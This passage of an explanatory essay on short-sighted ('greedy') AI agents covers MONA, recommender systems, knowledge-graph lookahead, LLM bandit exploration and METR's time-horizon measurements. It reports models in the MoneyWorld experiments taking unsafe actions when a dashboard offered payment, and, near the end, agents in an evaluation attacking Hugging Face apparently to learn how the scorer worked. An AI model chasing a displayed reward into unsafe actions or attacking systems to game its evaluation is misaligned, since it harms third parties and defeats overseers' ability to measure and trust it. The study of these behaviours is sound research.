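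The agents couldn't see their own previous action. If both previous actions had been equally common, defecting would have averaged 0 and cooperating −0.5, so the agents would have learned to defect. But an agent that keeps defecting mostly scores −0.5, and one that keeps cooperating mostly scores 0, so the agents' estimates mixed the effect of the present action with that of the previous one. An agent that could see its previous action could have learned a separate estimate for each row of the table, where defecting is better in both rows. An agent in a partly observed environment can therefore follow the greedy rule and still behave as if it cared about the future, because its estimates of the immediate score are wrong.

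Krueger and colleagues tried to restore short-sightedness by moving each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that the benefit of cooperating went to the next agent to arrive. This reduced cooperation almost to the level of ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20% in some cases with ten agents and replacements after every step.

It didn't work well in a more complicated simulation of a news recommender, where showing people an article always increased their interest in similar articles, and readers who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the mix of readers and their interests faster. At equal accuracy, population-based training changed the readers more than ordinary training did only when accuracy was above 60%. Less accurate recommenders apparently weren't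 good enough to benefit from changing their audience.

These are toy environments, and population-based training is an unusually strong form of selection because it copies entire agents. But companies also select among their systems. If a company trains ten versions of a recommender on one-step feedback and keeps the one with the most users at the end of the year, it is selecting for long-term effects that the training was meant to exclude. The same could happen to agents trained with MONA. One round of selection among ten versions is far weaker than thousands of rounds, so the effect may be small.

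### Chasing a displayed payoff

The language models that learned to chase a displayed payoff in Che and Wu's MoneyWorld experiments had trained only on harmless tasks about making money. In new situations, they always chose the safe action when no dashboard showed the payoff, but took an unsafe action when a dashboard offered payment for it. They went back to the safe action when the researchers hid the dashboard. Models of different sizes and from different families behaved the same way.

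The implications for greedy agents depend on how many steps each task has. A model might chase the displayed payoff as part of a plan in a task with many steps, but planning can't explain the result in a one-step task. *Why Letting an AI Watch Its Own Scoreboard Can Quietly Overwrite Its Safety* (2026), a podcast episode about the research, describes each task as a single multiple-choice decision. An AI system wrote the script, so the details may be wrong.

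If the podcast is right, the models were greedy agents in the sense used here, because there were no later scores to consider. Their behaviour is what the greedy rule predicts when an unsafe action offers the highest immediate score. MONA wouldn't have helped, since one-step training and ordinary training are the same when a task has only one step. The experiments also wouldn't show whether a short horizon stops an agent from pursuing later scores.

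The podcast also describes a version of the tasks where the wording of each option already revealed which one paid best. Models in that version went for the best-paying option whether or not they could see the dashboard, and changing the displayed numbers had no effect. Models learned to follow the dashboard only when they needed it to find out which option paid best. If that is correct, hiding the dashboard would prevent this habit but wouldn't stop a model from pursuing a badly chosen reward that it can recognise in some other way.

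## Greedy choice in language-model agents and recommender systems

Recommender systems, which select the videos, songs or articles people see on a website, are probably the most widespread systems that choose almost greedily. In a common design, a model predicts how likely a user is to respond to each item, for example by clicking on it, and the system shows the items with the highest predictions first. The score covers only the response to this recommendation, so it leaves out whether the user will come back next month.

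*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) describes the default recommender as one that "myopically optimizes for immediate engagement" and therefore never suggests a break. A break produces no immediate engagement, so the recommender always chooses another video, even if a break would keep the user with the service for longer. The paper compares this default with policies that do suggest breaks, but it uses datasets of film and book ratings instead of live users.

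Recommendations affect both who stays with a service and what it can recommend later. *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (2022) illustrates the second effect with two viewers, two producers and two periods. Suppose each viewer gets 10 points of satisfaction from the first producer's video and 7 from the second's. The first producer will make nothing in the second period. The second producer will make another video, but only if somebody watches their first-period video.

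A greedy recommender shows both viewers the better video, which earns 20 points now and nothing later. A recommender that looks ahead shows one of them the other video instead, which earns 17 points now and 14 more later, when both viewers watch the new one.

### Ranking by what happens over 60 days

*Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) reports a field experiment on an audio service that promoted shows in a banner on its home screen. The control group got recommendations aimed at the short term. For another group, the system ranked shows by their estimated long-term value, which combined the chance that the user would listen at all with the show's "stickiness", meaning how much listening would follow.

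Suppose a user has a 10% chance of trying one show and would then listen to it for 30 minutes in total. The user has a 5% chance of trying another show and would then listen to it for 200 minutes. Ranking by the chance of a listen puts the first show on top. Multiplying each chance by the minutes gives an expected listening time of 3 minutes for the first show and 10 for the second, so ranking by expected time puts the second show on top.

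Over 60 days, the median user in the long-term group listened for over 80% more minutes than the median user in the control group. The two systems mostly picked different shows, and the predictions of long-term listening were close to how much users actually listened.

The new system still chose greedily, taking the show with the highest score at each opportunity. The designers changed only the score, from a prediction of the immediate response to an estimate of Q. They could estimate Q because earlier users had already tried the same shows, leaving a record of how long they kept listening. One version of the system averaged that record for each show. New shows have no such record, and neither do most of the actions an agent takes when running a business.

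Listening time is also different from satisfaction. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) studies people who put up with items they turn out not to want, and concludes that long sessions don't guarantee satisfaction. In online experiments on a Chinese video platform with tens of millions of active users, a recommender that took this tolerance into account kept more of its users. Long experiments weren't feasible, according to the paper, because the business and its competitors might change during them.

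Short experiments can mislead, though. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) analyses a theoretical model in which better recommendations always lead to more users in the long run. Even in this model, a short test can find that a new algorithm improves recommendations while more people leave, or the reverse, because the test measures users that the old algorithm attracted and kept. The new algorithm would eventually have a different mix of users. A company that wants the score to include long-term effects therefore has to estimate them from evidence that may conflict.

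### Which parts of a language model are greedy

Developers often train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate replies, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and training makes highly scored replies more likely while penalising the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. The reward model gives one score to a whole reply, so training treats each reply as a single action. If a clarifying question annoys the user now but leads to a much better answer two turns later, it gets credit for the better answer only if the people who judged the question foresaw that benefit.

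Training isn't greedy within a reply, because the score depends on the last sentence as much as on the first. It can therefore favour an opening that raises the score only because of how the reply ends. A chat model trained this way on 500-token replies has a horizon of one reply, or 500 tokens.

Agents that use tools are different. A programming agent may read files, run tests and edit code hundreds of times before it finishes. If developers reward it for the final result, every step that led to that result can receive credit. MONA avoids assigning credit this way.

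| System | One action | What the score covers | Where it is greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender that ranks by clicks | One recommendation | The immediate response | In its choices |
| Recommender that ranks by long-term listening | One recommendation | The following weeks | In its choices, but the score contains the foresight |
| Chat model trained on whole replies | One reply | That reply | From one reply to the next, but not within a reply |
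| Tool-using agent trained on outcomes | One command or message | The result of the whole task | Not in its training |

The last row does not specify how the agent chooses actions while it works. It usually produces one action at a time without a separate search program, much as AlphaGo Zero's network can play without search. Each time, it takes an action that training made likely, which may not be the one that looks best at the moment.

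### Following links in a knowledge graph

Wang and colleagues, whose propositions show how badly a fixed step-wise score can fail, also tested language-model agents on questions that take several steps to answer. The agent moves through a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which links such as "directed by" connect people, places and things. To find the country where a film's director was born, it might go from the film to the director, then to the town where the director was born, and then to the country. The researchers gave the agent a part of the graph that always contained a path to the answer, so any failure came from the agent's choices.

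They compared three ways of choosing the next link:

- Single-step choice takes the link with the highest immediate score.
- Beam search keeps the eight partial paths with the highest total scores.
- Lookahead simulates two steps for each link and adds up the scores.

Single-step choice lost accuracy quickly as questions needed longer paths. Beam search helped a little, but only for a while. Lookahead also lost accuracy on longer paths, but more slowly.

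The researchers then examined the first step. They marked a link as a trap if it scored among the highest but led somewhere much worse than another available link, for example to a region from which the agent could no longer reach the answer. The table includes their own method, FLARE. The accuracy figures are averages over four language models and two agent frameworks on three sets of questions.

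| Method | First step is a trap | Finds the answer after its first error | ComplexWebQuestions | WebQSP | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 55.6% | 5.4% | 59.8% | 78.2% | 76.5% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% | 63.3% | 81.8% | 79.0% |
| Lookahead | 23.6% | 22.4% | 66.5% | 84.7% | 81.6% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% | 71.8% | 89.9% | 87.8% |

Beam search fell into more traps than single-step choice because it adds up short-sighted scores. A first link that leads to several attractive but useless links gets a high total. Beam search still answered more questions correctly, perhaps because it kept other paths open.

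In another test, Wang and colleagues chose the agent's first action. The methods performed equally well when that action was correct, and all of them failed when it was a trap. The researchers conclude that early short-sighted choices cause most of the failures. The first result supports this well, but the second is weaker evidence because some traps, by definition, cut the agent off from the answer.

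FLARE simulates 16 possible futures before each action, up to three steps deep, and considers at most eight candidate actions in each state. A language model compares the simulated futures and scores each as a whole. FLARE averages the scores of the futures that begin with each action, takes the action with the best average, and plans again from the new state. On ComplexWebQuestions, in one of the two frameworks, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 46.9% with single-step choice and 58.1% with FLARE, about the same as the much stronger GPT-4o scored with single-step choice (58.2%).

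FLARE's average gain over single-step choice was between 11 and 12 points on all three sets. Some of this gain may come not from foresight but from having a language model judge complete paths, which could be easier than judging single links. If foresight explained the whole gain, we might expect it to be clearly larger on ComplexWebQuestions, where paths usually have two to four links, than on WebQSP, where they mostly have one or two.

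The experiments in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* show less about how language models reason than the title suggests. Wang and colleagues call single-step choice a "reasoning-based policy", but the agent takes the link with the highest immediate score because the researchers set it up that way. The experiments therefore measure how much greedy choice hurts performance when the scores ignore later steps. They don't establish that a model free to write out its thoughts would choose greedily. The main diagnosis also used only the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which dates from 2024.

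FLARE also needs to simulate futures, which is easy in a graph because the program can follow a link and return without penalty. Wang and colleagues argue that the method works wherever an agent can simulate and evaluate possible futures, but doing so is difficult in a messy environment.

The researchers tested FLARE in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent completes chores by typing commands and some plausible-looking actions make the task impossible. ReAct, a framework in which a language model alternates between writing reasoning and acting, succeeded in 61.3% of tasks, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. An agent trained with reinforcement learning, which wrote out its thoughts but had no search program, reached 77.4%. The 0.4-point difference between the last two is less than one task in the 200 sampled.

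### Models that don't press the other buttons

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, use "greedy" to mean failing to explore. They told Gemma 2, a family of Google language models, that it was in a room with coloured buttons whose random rewards had different averages. The model picked a button 50 times, each time seeing its earlier choices and rewards.

With ten buttons, the models with 9 and 27 billion parameters tried 6.5 of them on average, and the one with 2 billion tried 4. Hardly any model tried a new button after the first ten steps. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about a quarter of the buttons. When the smallest model's history showed many presses of one button, it pressed that button again 96% of the time, whether or not its reward was high.

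The largest model usually pressed the wrong button even when it had correctly worked out which one to press. The researchers asked it to use the upper confidence bound method, which adds each button's average reward to a bonus that is larger for rarely pressed buttons, then picks the button with the highest total. The model worked out the right button 87% of the time, but in those cases it pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of them, it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (the paper's introduction gives 64%).

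Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models with reinforcement learning on their own written reasoning. Training credited each choice with later rewards as well as its own, so it could reinforce a press that gave the model useful information. After 30,000 updates, the share of the ten buttons that the smallest model tried had risen by about 12 percentage points. The model also lost fewer points, but it still explored too little.

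Two simple changes helped more. The first had the model try every button once at the start, after which the largest model did almost as well as the upper confidence bound method. The second added 1 point during training whenever the model pressed a new button, which raised the share of buttons it tried from 50% to 70%. This bonus also puts foresight into the score, because it would give even an agent with a horizon of one a reason to explore.

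The researchers expect larger models to behave similarly, but they didn't test any. They also note that 50 steps were too few for their 20-button games.

### Tasks that take people a week

In 2025, small language models kept pressing the same button. The best models could not reliably do the work of a remote assistant. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that agents seemed to struggle more with putting many actions together than with the skills needed for any one of them. This is consistent with agents that can handle single steps but plan badly. By late 2026, frontier models were completing much longer tasks.

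*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's "time horizon" for models. A model's time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. This differs from an agent's horizon in the sense used here, which is the number of steps that enter into its choice. METR's 2025 post of the same title reports that the time a task takes people strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it.

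*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The last estimate has a wide confidence interval, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had.

In November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Relying on a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

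The update also included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems and that its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

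Even on tasks with checkable answers, multiplying the length of task an AI can complete by the same factor may not always be equally impressive. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

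METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes limitations that METR listed for its original tasks. A program could score all of them, none involved other agents, and very few punished mistakes. The last limitation matters most for greedy agents, because a trap does harm only if the agent can't undo the mistake. An agent that can run the tests, see them fail and try again doesn't need to foresee the failure.

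Results from inside OpenAI are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data like these that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's figures are estimates of success on its own tasks, so we can't compare them directly with METR's, but the tasks its agents completed just under half the time took two to four hours, far less than a working week.

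Even the lower figures are hard to explain if the agent maximises a raw immediate score. Someone who spends three hours fixing a program may spend the first hour reading code, which doesn't make any test pass. An agent that completes such tasks half the time must have some source of foresight.

### Stored foresight or written lookahead

One explanation is that training has stored the foresight in the agent. When developers reward an agent for finishing a task, they reinforce the early steps that helped. After enough tasks, a coding agent may read the code first because this worked before, without considering what will follow. It would then choose steps much as a chess network that plays well without search chooses moves. Wang and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as planning done in advance and stored in the model's parameters.

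Schmied and colleagues provide fairly direct evidence that a language model can learn to explore well without writing out its calculations. They trained the smallest Gemma model to imitate 32,000 games played with the upper confidence bound method. One version learned to write out the calculation and another learned only the choices. Both lost about as few points as the method itself. The second version wrote nothing down, so it must have stored what it needed to explore.

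The other explanation is that written reasoning is a kind of lookahead. If an agent writes that deleting a file would break the installer, and then leaves the file alone, it has looked ahead without using a search program. Wang and colleagues say that ordinary step-by-step reasoning doesn't explicitly evaluate the future, but a model can still write down consequences and compare them. In their comparison of agents in ALFWorld, they credit the trained agent that writes out its thoughts with partial lookahead.

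That agent's score of 77.4% also doesn't show which of the two explanations is right. The agent had been trained on outcomes and reasoned in writing, and either could account for its matching FLARE.

Removing the written reasoning is a more useful test, much like switching off the search in a chess program. After reinforcement learning, the smallest Gemma model without written reasoning barely matched the untrained model with it. Raising the reasoning limit from 256 to 512 tokens brought this model up to the level of the trained 9-billion-parameter one. Written reasoning clearly helped, but pressing a button didn't change the buttons' later rewards, so the models may have used the space to track averages instead of looking ahead. The same comparison would be more informative for a frontier model on a task with traps.

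I expect both explanations to be true for frontier agents. Training on outcomes can teach a model when to think ahead and which consequences to consider, much as AlphaGo Zero's trained network guided its search. The knowing–doing gap in the largest Gemma model suggests that such training matters, since reasoning helps an agent little if it doesn't act on its conclusions.

Developers can reward good outcomes only if they can recognise them, and a model that imagines two futures has to judge which is better. This need for evaluation may be why models are much better at programming than at designing tests for AI systems. Newsroom America attributes recent gains in programming and mathematics to reinforcement learning with automatically checked solutions, and notes that this method is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

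Foresight from either source also gives agents back a motive to interfere over many steps. METR reported in August 2026 that when agents in an OpenAI evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, they seemed mainly interested in how the evaluation's scorer worked. They pursued this over many steps, which a greedy agent would have had no reason to do unless each step immediately raised its score.
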